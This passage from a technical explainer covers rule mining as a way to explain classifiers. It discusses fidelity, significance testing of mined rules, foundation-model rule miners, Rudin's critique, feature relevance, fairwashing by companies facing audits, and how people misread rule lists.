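On new rows, C2 does slightly better than Precision with fewer than half as many rules. Precision looks clearly best on the rows used for learning, but its rules disagree with the model almost six times as often on new rows.

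Balanced agreement averages the agreement rates within each predicted class, so a program that always names the most common class scores only 0.5 on a two-class problem. Plain fidelity needs an explicit comparison with that constant answer. If b is the share of rows in the most common predicted class, then

share of disagreements removed = (fidelity − b) / (1 − b).

By this measure, Takemura and Inoue's rule sets removed only a third of the disagreements, although they agreed with a boosted ensemble on 86% of the rows in the Adult dataset.

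An explanation's fidelity can be measured without true outcomes, unlike a classifier's accuracy. A bank can run its model on this month's applicants and immediately check the rules against the model's predictions, years before anyone knows who will repay.

### Minimum support and minimum confidence

Lowering the minimum support gives the analyst more rules to choose from, but this soon stops helping. In *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules*, Karabulut, Daza and colleagues (2026) ran FP-Growth with a minimum confidence of 0.8 and at most two conditions per rule. They then built classifiers from the rules with CBA (Liu, Hsu and Ma, 1998) and CORELS. The table gives averages over five small datasets (72 to 155 rows) and five larger ones (286 to 8,124 rows).

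| Minimum support | Small datasets: candidates | Accuracy | Larger datasets: candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 266 | 79.7% | 13,454 | 84.9% |
| 0.2 | 422 | 80.0% | 14,882 | 88.1% |
| 0.1 | 934 | 83.5% | 19,588 | 87.9% |
| 0.05 | 2,066 | 83.1% | 44,424 | 88.1% |
| 0.01 | 13,991 | 83.3% | 59,603 | 88.0% |

Lowering the minimum support below 0.1 on the small datasets, or below 0.2 on the larger ones, hardly changes accuracy but greatly increases the number of candidates. At 0.01, a combination in a small dataset counts as frequent if one or two people share it. Accuracy here measures agreement with the true classes, so it is only indirect evidence of how closely the rules match the model.

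Raising the minimum confidence is a poor way to remove unreliable rules, as Liu, Zhang and Wong (2011) showed on the German credit data in *Controlling False Positives in Association Rule Mining*. They mined 13,064 candidate rules that predict good credit, which 70% of the applicants have. A minimum confidence of 0.85 would keep 834 rules whose evidence is too weak to rule out chance. Raising it to 0.9 would discard 247 rules with very strong evidence, because those rules cover many people but are right slightly less than 90% of the time.

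### How many rules hold by luck

A rule about a trained classifier can arise by chance because of which rows happen to be in the table, even though the classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same row. If eight people in the table share three feature values and the model refuses them all, it may still approve most of the next eight who share those values.

A statistical test at the usual threshold has a 5% risk of mistaking chance for a real association, and a rule miner in effect runs thousands of tests. With 14 features cut into k ranges each, there are 14k + 91k² + 364k³ possible sets of one, two or three conditions.

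| Ranges per feature | Possible condition sets | 5% of them | Average rows per set of three conditions, in a table of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,304 | 165 | 125 |
| 3 | 10,689 | 534 | 37 |
| 5 | 47,845 | 2,392 | 8 |
| 10 | 373,240 | 18,662 | 1 |

With five ranges, up to about 2,400 condition sets would pass the test even if no features were related to the model's answers. The real number would be somewhat lower, because a set that covers only a few rows often cannot reach the 5% threshold. Finer ranges make the problem worse because they add tests and leave fewer rows for each.

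Liu, Zhang and Wong generated random tables of 2,000 rows and 40 features that contained no real rules. With a minimum support of 200 rows or fewer, testing at the 5% level without correction produced at least one false rule in every table. Webb (2007), in *Discovering Significant Patterns*, also found many spurious patterns in random data, and many patterns from real data failed statistically sound tests.

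Misleading rules like "tea, so coffee" can fill the top of a list. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (Hämäläinen and Webb, 2017) cites the Covtype dataset, where the top 197,183,686 rules found with minimum support and confidence all had a lift below 1.

### Fisher's exact test on one rule

Fisher's exact test measures how easily luck could produce a rule. It keeps the number of rows in each class and the number of rows that meet the conditions, and treats every way of assigning the classes to the rows as equally likely. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the probability that exactly k of the covered rows belong to the class is

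P(k) = C(n(c), k) × C(N − n(c), n(X) − k) / C(N, n(X)).

The p-value is the sum of P(k) over every k that is no more probable than the observed one. For "low income, so refuse", there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose which five of the ten applicants the model refuses. In one of them, all five refused applicants have low income, and in another, none do. These two outcomes are equally probable, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. The rule "rent and short job, so refuse" covers only three people and has a p-value of 20/120, or 0.17, although both rules have a confidence of 1.0.

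A single exception greatly raises the p-value of a rule that covers few rows. In a table of 20 rows, 11 of them in the class the rule predicts, Liu, Zhang and Wong calculate a p-value of 0.014 for a rule that is right on all six rows it covers, and 0.157 if it is right on five of them.

Even weak rules pass a significance test when the table is large, as with BARBE's generated rows. On the Adult data, which has 32,561 rows, more than 80% of the rules had p-values below 10⁻¹², so the analyst still needs lift and confidence to find the strong ones.

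Fisher's test can also show whether an extra condition improves a rule. Li's method for removing redundant rules doesn't account for chance. In an invented example from Hämäläinen and Webb, 80% of the 500 patients who do sports have no heart disease, compared with 80.8% of the women in that group. Li's method would keep the rule for women who do sports because of that small gain. Fisher's test comparing the women with the men in the group gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.35, so chance could easily produce the difference.

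### Correcting for thousands of tests

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the risk of reporting even one false rule at 5% or less. For 47,845 condition sets, the cutoff is about 0.000001. If the model refuses half of all applicants, a rule with no exceptions must cover at least 21 rows of a large table to pass.

Other corrections discard fewer real rules:

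- Layered cutoffs, proposed by Webb, divide the 5% equally among rule lengths before dividing by the number of tests at each length. For the 14 features with five ranges, the cutoffs would be 0.00024 for one condition, 0.000007 for two and 0.0000004 for three. Short rules pass much more easily, at a small cost to long ones.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false rules among those reported. It sorts the p-values and finds the last one that is at most its rank times 0.05, divided by the number of tests. If 1,000 rules qualify out of 47,845 tests, the cutoff is 0.001, a thousand times looser than Bonferroni's.
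- A permutation test shuffles the model's predictions among the rows, perhaps 1,000 times, and records the lowest p-value after each shuffle. The cutoff is the value that only 5% of the shuffles beat. Shuffling leaves the conditions unchanged, so the miner has to run only once.
- A holdout check mines rules on one part of the table and tests only the chosen rules on the other, so the correction covers dozens of tests instead of thousands.

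On the German credit data, the permutation cutoff was almost five times as high as the Bonferroni cutoff (0.000018 against 0.0000038). Many of the 13,064 rules cover nearly the same people, so they amount to far fewer independent tests, and the Bonferroni correction doesn't account for this overlap.

Researchers disagree about holdout checks. Hämäläinen and Webb consider them powerful because they need few tests. Liu, Zhang and Wong advise against them because splitting the table halves the rows behind each rule, which raises the p-value steeply. They planted a rule with a confidence of 0.6 that covered 400 of 2,000 rows. The permutation test found it in almost every table and the Bonferroni correction found it in 44 out of 100, while the holdout check did worse than both.

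The objection that a holdout check leaves fewer rows for mining assumes that the analyst has only one table to divide. When the rules describe a classifier, the analyst can often collect more rows, have the model label them, and use them for the check. The fidelity score uses the same new rows.

### When the table is small

Correcting for multiple tests can't make up for having too few rows. The loan table allows 26 condition sets, so the Bonferroni cutoff would be 0.0019. With ten rows, five of them refusals, the lowest possible p-value is 0.008, so even a rule that describes the model exactly would fail.

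Hämäläinen and Webb call such tests untestable and suggest leaving them out of the count, since a rule that cannot pass the test cannot be a false discovery. In a table of 1,000 rows with five ranges per feature, a set of three conditions covers eight rows on average, and the lowest p-value it can reach is about 0.008 if the classes are equally common. If every set of three were left out, 2,345 tests would remain and the cutoff would rise from 0.000001 to 0.00002.

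Confidence is also a rough estimate when it comes from only a few rows. If the model refused only 37% of all renters with short jobs, a sample of three would still contain only refusals about one time in 20. To show with the same certainty that a rule is right at least 95% of the time, the analyst needs 59 matching rows with no exceptions.

### Asking a neural network instead of counting

Some recent methods replace counts with a neural network's estimates. *Neurosymbolic Association Rule Mining from Tabular Data* (Karabulut, Groth and Degeler, 2025) presents Aerial+, which trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each row and then reconstructs it. The program marks a few values in a row, leaves the rest undecided, and reads the reconstruction. If the network reproduces the marked values with enough confidence and gives a high probability to some other value, the program outputs a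 rule. This is the fast method that Karabulut and colleagues ran on gene-expression tables. It needs many rows to learn from, and its rules covered only 40% of a cervical cancer dataset with 72 rows.

TabProbe, from the 2026 paper by Karabulut and colleagues, uses a tabular foundation model instead. Such a network has already trained on a great many other tables. It takes a new table as input and predicts a missing column without further training. TabProbe goes through these steps:

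1. Choose one or two features and a value for each, such as "antiviral = yes" and "malaise = yes". Build a probe row that gives these values a probability of 1 and spreads the probability equally over the values of every other feature.
2. Take each feature in turn, remove it from the table and the probe, show the model the remaining columns as examples, and have it predict the missing value for the probe.
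3. Accept the conditions if the model gives each chosen value at least a probability τₐ.
4. Output a rule for every other value that gets at least a probability τ_c.

In the paper's example, the two conditions score 0.81, which exceeds the threshold τₐ of 0.6, and the model gives "patient lives" a probability of 0.92, which exceeds the threshold τ_c of 0.8, so TabProbe outputs the rule. The experiments used a τ_c of 0.8. They used a τₐ of 0.5, or 0.3 when the rules had to predict a class.

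The first threshold can reject conditions that predict the class well. In step 2 the model predicts each chosen value without seeing it, so a single condition passes only if its value is easy to guess. An income range that holds a fifth of the applicants would probably score around 0.2 and fail, however well it predicts refusal. Karabulut and colleagues had to lower τₐ to 0.1 or 0.05 on two datasets to get rules for the class.

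TabProbe was tested with three foundation models, again passing the rules to CBA and CORELS. On the small datasets, the best of the three, TabPFN-2.5, gave 84.5% accuracy with 657 candidates. FP-Growth reached 83.5% at its best setting with 934 candidates, and Aerial+ reached 80.7%. On the larger datasets, FP-Growth was ahead by 88.1% to 86.5%. The foundation models were also the slowest methods, although they took less than a minute on a table of 8,124 rows and up to 120 items. The results make TabProbe a reasonable choice for small tables but don't show that it finds much that counting misses.

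All these tests used the true classes, so the rules express the foundation model's probabilities for those classes, not the behaviour of a separate classifier. An analyst could put another classifier's predictions in the class column. The foundation model would then infer that classifier's behaviour from a sample of its predictions, and the rules would be mined from the foundation model, so errors could enter at both stages. If the foundation model is itself the classifier, the rules come directly from it, though from artificial probe rows that would never occur in use. In either case, the analyst can compute each rule's ordinary confidence on fresh rows that the classifier has labelled.

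### Why not use the rules as the model?

If a short list of rules matches a classifier closely, the list could replace the classifier. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the original. If the rules agree with the model on 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and Rudin concludes that people then cannot trust either the explanations or the model. The paper suggests calling such rules "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed policy that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

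The more closely the rules match the model, the less accuracy the bank could lose by switching to the rules, which supports Rudin's argument. The two can differ in accuracy only because of rows on which they disagree. If the model is right on 85% of rows and the rules agree with it on 95%, the rules are right on at least 80%.

Rules that imitate a model are not the best candidates to replace it. Maszczyk and colleagues compared rules learned from XGBoost's predictions with XGBoost itself on the true classes, and the rules did not have higher balanced accuracy on any dataset. Learning the rules from the true classes is a fairer test of whether rules can replace the model. CORELS does this by searching mined itemsets for an ordered rule list, and it can prove that no other list built from them strikes a better balance between errors and length. Rudin reports that a CORELS list of three rules,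 which uses only age and the number of past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS.

Luck and colleagues trained simple classifiers on single-condition rules and compared them with random forests and boosted trees on five real datasets of 150 to 625 rows. The rule-based classifiers had a higher average F1 on four datasets and a slightly lower one on the fifth (98.7 against 99.0). However, the comparison favours the rules because it takes the best of four rule-based classifiers on each dataset. Models have also improved since 2018. Karabulut and colleagues write that tabular foundation models consistently outperform traditional methods, so simple rules may now have a larger gap to close.

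The strongest reply to Rudin is that people who want an explanation often have no power to replace the model. COMPAS, for example, belongs to a company. A researcher, a regulator or a defendant's lawyer may be able to collect its scores, but cannot make a court use three rules instead. Rudin recognises the commercial obstacle and sees policy as the only way around it. Until policy changes, mining rules from the outputs is one of the few ways outsiders can examine such a model.

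The argument about the wrong 10% is also weaker for rules than it sounds. The analyst can compare the model's prediction with the rules' prediction for any applicant and, when they differ, report that the rules don't explain that case. But matching predictions don't guarantee that the model based its prediction on the conditions in the rule.

An owner who can replace the model can test Rudin's objection by learning one rule list from the true classes and another from the model's predictions. If the first list is as accurate as the model on new rows, there is little reason to keep the model. If it is clearly less accurate, the difference is the accuracy the model adds, and the second list is still useful for describing the model.

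## Does a rule show what the model relies on?

Models A and B give the same ten answers in the loan table, although A uses only income and B refuses anyone with at least two disadvantages among income, housing and job length. If the bank uses model A, housing and job length have no effect on its decisions, but the rule "rent and short job, so refuse" still has a confidence of 1.0, because the three applicants it covers all have low incomes.

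Anyone who can run the model can find this out by changing the rows. The table shows how many of the ten answers change when an analyst switches a feature to its other value in every row.

| Feature switched in every row | Answers that change under model A | Answers that change under model B |
|---|---|---|
| income | 10 | 4 |
| housing | 0 | 2 |
| job length | 0 | 2 |
| housing and job length together | 0 | 6 |

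### Two models, one list of rules

Mined rules depend only on the table of predictions, so two models that agree on every row produce the same rules, whatever features each one uses. Collecting more data doesn't change this if the bank has no customers of the kinds on which models A and B disagree.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity, matching every prediction of the model, without using any of the model's features. In their proof, two features always have the same value. The model predicts 1 when the second feature is at least 0, and the explanation predicts 1 when the first is at least 0, so they always agree. The first feature is a proxy for the second, meaning that it carries the same information. Real proxies are usually imperfect, but the paper notes that features such as a postal code can reveal a person's race.

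Rules can also leave out a feature that the model uses. If the bank used model B, the single rule "low income, so refuse" would still match all ten answers. A method that stops once its rules cover every refusal, as CFIRE does, could stop there and leave out housing and job length. Rules also can't reveal that the model uses a feature if that feature never varies in the data. If model B also refused every loan in dollars, a table of people who all borrow in euros would not show this.

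Lakkaraju and Bastani produced both errors at once, using data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail. They asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

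To explain this model, they adapted MUSE, which builds its rules from frequent itemsets. They deleted every candidate itemset that mentioned race or gender and added a reward for including the two features the students wanted. The resulting rules agreed with the model on 98.2% of held-out defendants, compared with 98.9% for rules that included all four of these features and 97.3% for rules that included none of them. Fidelity therefore gives almost no indication of which features the model uses.

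### Fixing some features and redrawing the rest

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, use a definition that measures how far a set of features settles a model's answer. Let f be the model, x a row, K a set of features and z a random row. Then

relevance of K for x = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z has the same values as x on K).

The local relevance of K for a row is how often the model's prediction stays the same when the analyst keeps that row's features in K fixed and redraws all the others. The global relevance of K is the average of its local relevance over all rows.

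The idea is older than this paper. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) traces one form of it to 2012 work on the "same decision probability", and *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) credits the present form to Wäldchen and colleagues. An anchor's precision is a closely related quantity.

If z is a random row of the loan table, relevance equals confidence. When K contains housing and job length, applicants 1, 2 and 3 match applicant 1, and the model refuses all three. The relevance is therefore 1.0, the same as the confidence of the rule "rent and short job, so refuse". If z comes from the wider population of applicants, the confidence computed from the table estimates the relevance.

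Redrawing each feature independently gives a different result. Each value in the loan table occurs five times, so all eight combinations of income, housing and job length become equally likely. Half of the renters with short jobs then have high incomes, and model A approves them, so the rule's confidence falls to 0.5, the base rate. Under model B it stays at 1.0, because renting and a short job already count as two disadvantages. Global relevance also differs between the two models.

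| Features held fixed | Rows from the table, either model | Independent draws, model A | Independent draws, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| income and housing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| housing and job length | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If no features were fixed, every figure would be 0.5. Measured on the table's own rows, housing and job length have a relevance of 0.8 because they are correlated with income. Drawing each feature independently removes that correlation, so only the features' effect on the model's answers remains.

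### What independent draws cost

Drawing features independently also creates people who could not exist. Koriche and Bounia explained a neural network trained on COMPAS with three yes-or-no features: whether the person is over 31, has more than two prior offences, and is in the age category "less than 25". Independent draws produce people who are both over 31 and under 25, and the network's answers for them affect the score. Koriche and Bounia acknowledge that their method does not capture the dependencies in real data, and suggest extending it to distributions that do.

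Researchers had already debated the same choice for Shapley values. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for setting a feature's value by hand and leaving the distribution of the others unchanged. Otherwise, a common cause can make a feature look influential even when changing it would not affect the prediction. In the loan table, renters are refused more often because they tend to have low incomes, but buying a home would not change model A's decision for a renter.

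*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right kind of Shapley value depends on the purpose. For a model that predicts loan defaults, Shapley values based on changing features independently were better guides to changing the model's prediction. In a study of gene activity, which aimed to learn about biology, Shapley values that respected the correlations between features recovered more of the truly relevant genes from a sparse model. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects to focusing on the model by default, because people often cannot change one feature at a time. For example, taking a better-paid job may also reset a person's job length.

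An analyst can use both measures. If a rule has high confidence on real rows but much lower confidence on independent draws, its conditions probably stand in for something else the model relies on. The analyst can look at the drawn rows that lowered the confidence and check whether they describe people who could exist.

### Finding the best set of features

Checking the relevance of one set of features is easy, but finding the best small set is hard. Koriche and Bounia summarise earlier results showing that, when explaining a single prediction, finding the most relevant set of a given size is NP-hard even for decision trees, so no known method is fast in every case. The problem is harder still for neural networks. Finding a set whose size is reliably close to the smallest possible is also NP-hard.

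*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) considers sets of features that guarantee a tree's answer. A simple procedure quickly finds a set from which no feature can be removed, but finding the smallest set that guarantees the answer is intractable unless P = NP. According to *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, a set that determines a model's answer with probability 0.999999 can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest set that determines it with certainty. In one of the paper's examples, certainty requires 251 features.

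Global explanations are easier to find. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) studies both kinds, and Koriche and Bounia report its finding that a greedy method, which adds one feature at a time, can approximate the smallest global explanation over a fixed dataset but not the smallest local one. Their own contribution is a method for global explanations when the features are independent. It relies on a simple identity. Count a refusal as +1 and an approval as −1, and let m be the model's average answer among rows that share the same values on K. Then

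global relevance = (1 + the average of m²) / 2.

With independent draws, model B refuses three quarters of applicants with low incomes, so m is 0.5 for these applicants and −0.5 for the others. The average of m² is 0.25, which gives the 0.625 in the table. The method estimates these averages by running the model on generated rows. It drops features with little influence and tries every combination of the rest up to a chosen size.

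Koriche and Bounia tested the new method on neural networks trained on nine datasets with 8 to 20 features, with each feature reduced to two values. It found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for a greedy method. But on the five datasets reported in detail, the relevance of the greedy method's sets was at most 0.018 below the best possible. The greedy method also took a fraction of a second, whereas the new method took 4 to 41 minutes to find sets of five features. The new method had a clear advantage only on artificial models in which several features matter together but not separately, a kind of interaction that CIE's threshold can miss.

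The theoretical guarantee is weak at the settings used in the experiments. It allows a relevance up to 0.35 below the best, when relevance only ranges from 0.5 to 1, and the experiments used a hundredth of the samples the theory requires. The experimental results are better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

For the German credit network, the best three features were whether the applicant has a checking account, whether the loan runs for more than 18 months, and whether savings are below 100. Two random applicants who match on all three get the same answer from the network about 75% of the time. A rule list that gives each group of matching applicants its most common answer has higher fidelity. If every group were equally mixed, it would agree with the network on about 86% of applicants.

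### Checking what the model uses

The most direct check is to take rows that satisfy a rule, change the feature in one of its conditions, rerun the model and count how many predictions change. The analyst should change pairs of features as well as single ones. Applicant 1 has all three disadvantages, so model B still refuses this applicant when any one feature is changed. An analyst who tested only single features would wrongly conclude that none of this applicant's features matter.

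The new values should also be plausible. When testing a rule about age, it makes sense to take replacement ages from otherwise similar applicants and to change linked features together. If the prediction changes only for people who could not exist, the model responds to the feature, but we learn little about how it treats real applicants.

A second check is to plant a known dependence. Researchers build or train a model known to use certain features, mine rules from its predictions, and see whether those features appear in the rules. BARBE's test on decision trees works this way. Such a test is too easy if no other feature can replace the planted one. Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail model is a harder case because other features could largely replace race and gender. But a planted test checks the method only on the planted model, so the analyst has to assume that the real model is similar enough.

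The third check is retraining without a feature, which tests whether the others can replace it. In the loan table, a model without income could match at most eight of the ten answers, because applicants 4 and 6 have the same housing and job length but receive different answers, as do applicants 5 and 9. Leaving out housing would not reduce the number of matches. But a new model may also do just as well without a feature that the original model uses. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, the original model uses only the second feature, and a new model without it would be just as good.

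Retraining is more useful for showing how easily someone could hide a feature. Lakkaraju and Bastani call the disagreement between the original model and the best model without the forbidden features the restriction error. They also prove a limit on how much fidelity the rules lose by leaving those features out:

disagreement of the best rules without the features ≤ disagreement of the best rules with them + 2 × restriction error + any extra loss from banning the features in the rules.

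Suppose ordinary rules disagree with a model on 2% of rows, a model retrained without race disagrees with the original on 3%, and the extra loss is zero. Then some rule list that never mentions race disagrees with the original model on at most 8% of rows. So when the restriction error is small, high fidelity can't rule out that the model uses race.

### Choosing rules that hide unfairness

A company under investigation could exploit this freedom deliberately. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, named the practice after its purpose, which is to make an unfair model appear fair. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in how often the model gives the favourable answer. Their program, LaundryML, modifies CORELS, the search for ordered rule lists, so that it minimises

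(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness of the rules + λ × number of rules.

A larger β puts more weight on looking fair. The program produces many rule lists, and a dishonest company can choose among them. Aïvodji and colleagues made 50 lists for a random forest at each of 12 settings, kept those whose gap was at most half the forest's, and took the one with the highest fidelity.

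| Dataset | Gap in the forest's answers | Gap in the rules' answers | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income (women and men) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| Recidivism (black and white defendants) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

The result for Adult is more worrying than the one for the recidivism data. On the recidivism data, the rules disagree with the forest on a quarter of defendants, so an auditor who asked for the fidelity would have reason to be suspicious. On Adult, the chosen rules more than halve the gap while agreeing with the model far more often than a rule that puts everyone in the lower income class. That rule would leave no gap, but on this dataset it typically agrees with a model only about three quarters of the time.

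Aïvodji and colleagues also produced explanations for individuals. For each of 2,634 women whom the forest had placed in the lower income class, they found a list that gave her the same answer as the forest and had no gap among similar people. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each list had to match the forest only for that one woman. A list that put everyone in the lower class would meet both requirements.

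Two years later, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2021) tested the practice on four datasets and four kinds of model, using rule lists, decision trees and logistic regression as explanations. Logistic regressions with less than half of the model's unfairness still had a fidelity above 92% on Adult and above 81% on COMPAS, only slightly lower than explanations with no fairness requirement. On a third dataset, about credit defaults, fidelity was above 90%, but there was little unfairness to hide, because the models' own unfairness was only 0.01 to 0.04, depending on the model and the measure of fairness.

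The 2019 paper found slightly lower fidelity on people for whom the company had not tailored the explanation, which might have let auditors detect the practice. The 2021 paper found comparable fidelity on new people and on other models trained for the same task. It concludes that a change in fidelity alone is not a workable way to detect manipulated explanations.

An auditor should test the model directly, not the explanation that the company supplies, because the results can differ. In the 2019 paper, the team ran FairML, which ranks features by their influence on a model's output, on both the forest and the rules. On Adult, gender ranked second for the forest and last for the rules. On the recidivism data, race ranked fifth for the forest and thirteenth for the rules.

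Even this fails if the company can change the answers it gives the auditor. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, consider a company that provides a special interface for audits and runs a different model for its customers. They prove that an auditor with no other source cannot detect any deception that meets the fairness threshold. Rules mined from that interface would describe the wrong model, even if their fidelity were high.

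One proposed remedy is to check the company's answers against a second source that it doesn't control, such as the service's public website. The two sources don't have to match perfectly, as long as the auditor knows how often honest answers would differ. The auditor must estimate that rate from independent data, because the company could otherwise pass off its deception as ordinary noise. In a test on the Adult dataset, the auditor compared 127 of 750 queries with a second source and guessed each person's gender from their name with 94.2% accuracy. The audit detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

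### How people misread rules

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how explanations affected trust in the bail model. They showed 41 of the law students either the model itself or one of the three sets of rules, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| the model itself, which uses race and gender | 9.1% |
| rules with race, gender and the two features that students wanted | 10% |
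| rules with none of these four features | 70% |
| rules with the two wanted features, without race or gender | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The students had been warned that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but most still treated the absence of race and gender from the rules as evidence about the model. Another six students could ask MUSE for rules organised around features they chose, including race and gender, and only one of them trusted the model.

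People may also misjudge the numbers attached to a rule. In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) considered how twenty effects known from psychology might each distort people's reading of rules. Several of these effects apply directly to lists of mined rules.

One bias is insensitivity to sample size, the tendency to focus too much on how strong a pattern is and too little on how many cases support it. In a classic experiment, people judged whether a large or a small hospital would more often have days on which over 60% of babies born were boys. Only 22% correctly chose the small one. Similarly, readers may prefer a rule with 90% confidence and 1% support to one with 80% confidence and 10% support.

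Readers can also misinterpret the word "and". In one study, about a quarter of participants took it to mean everyone in either group. A reader who read "rent and short job" this way would think the rule covers seven of the ten applicants instead of three, and the model approves two of those seven.

People also confuse a conditional probability with its inverse. All the refused applicants have been in their job for a short time or rent their home, but this doesn't mean that the model refuses everyone who meets either condition. CEGA's characteristic rules make this mistake especially easy because they go from the class to the conditions.

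Repetition can make a statement more believable, and lists of mined rules are very repetitive. Renting appears in four of the seven refusal rules from the loan table, although model A ignores it. Removing redundant rules should reduce this effect. Kliegr and colleagues also recommend giving counts instead of percentages. "The model refused all three renters with short jobs" makes it clearer how little evidence there is than "confidence 100%, support 30%". They also suggest giving an uncertainty range for the confidence.

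Most of this is extrapolated from general psychology, because Kliegr and colleagues found no existing study of these biases in machine learning. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) provides some direct evidence. It asked people which of two rules was more plausible, using rules that varied in length, support and confidence. Kliegr and colleagues report that the results are consistent with the tendency to neglect sample size. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of later experiments, describes similar problems with other kinds of explanation. In one study, even random heatmaps presented as explanations increased people's trust.

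More recent work suggests that more explanations may not correct a misreading. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. Participants usually understood what an explanation showed, but when they needed information it didn't show, they often relied on their own assumptions. For example, some took a curve showing how one person's score changes with one feature as a measure of that feature's importance. Extra explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct these misreadings.

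Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first tells the user what the current explanation cannot establish and why, and then offers one that answers the question. In a study with 316 participants, the chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The study used feature scores and curves, not rules, but the same approach would be easy to apply to a list of mined rules. If a refused applicant asks whether buying a home would help, the chatbot could explain that the rule "rent and short job, so refuse" doesn't answer this, and then run the model on the same application with "rent" changed to "own".
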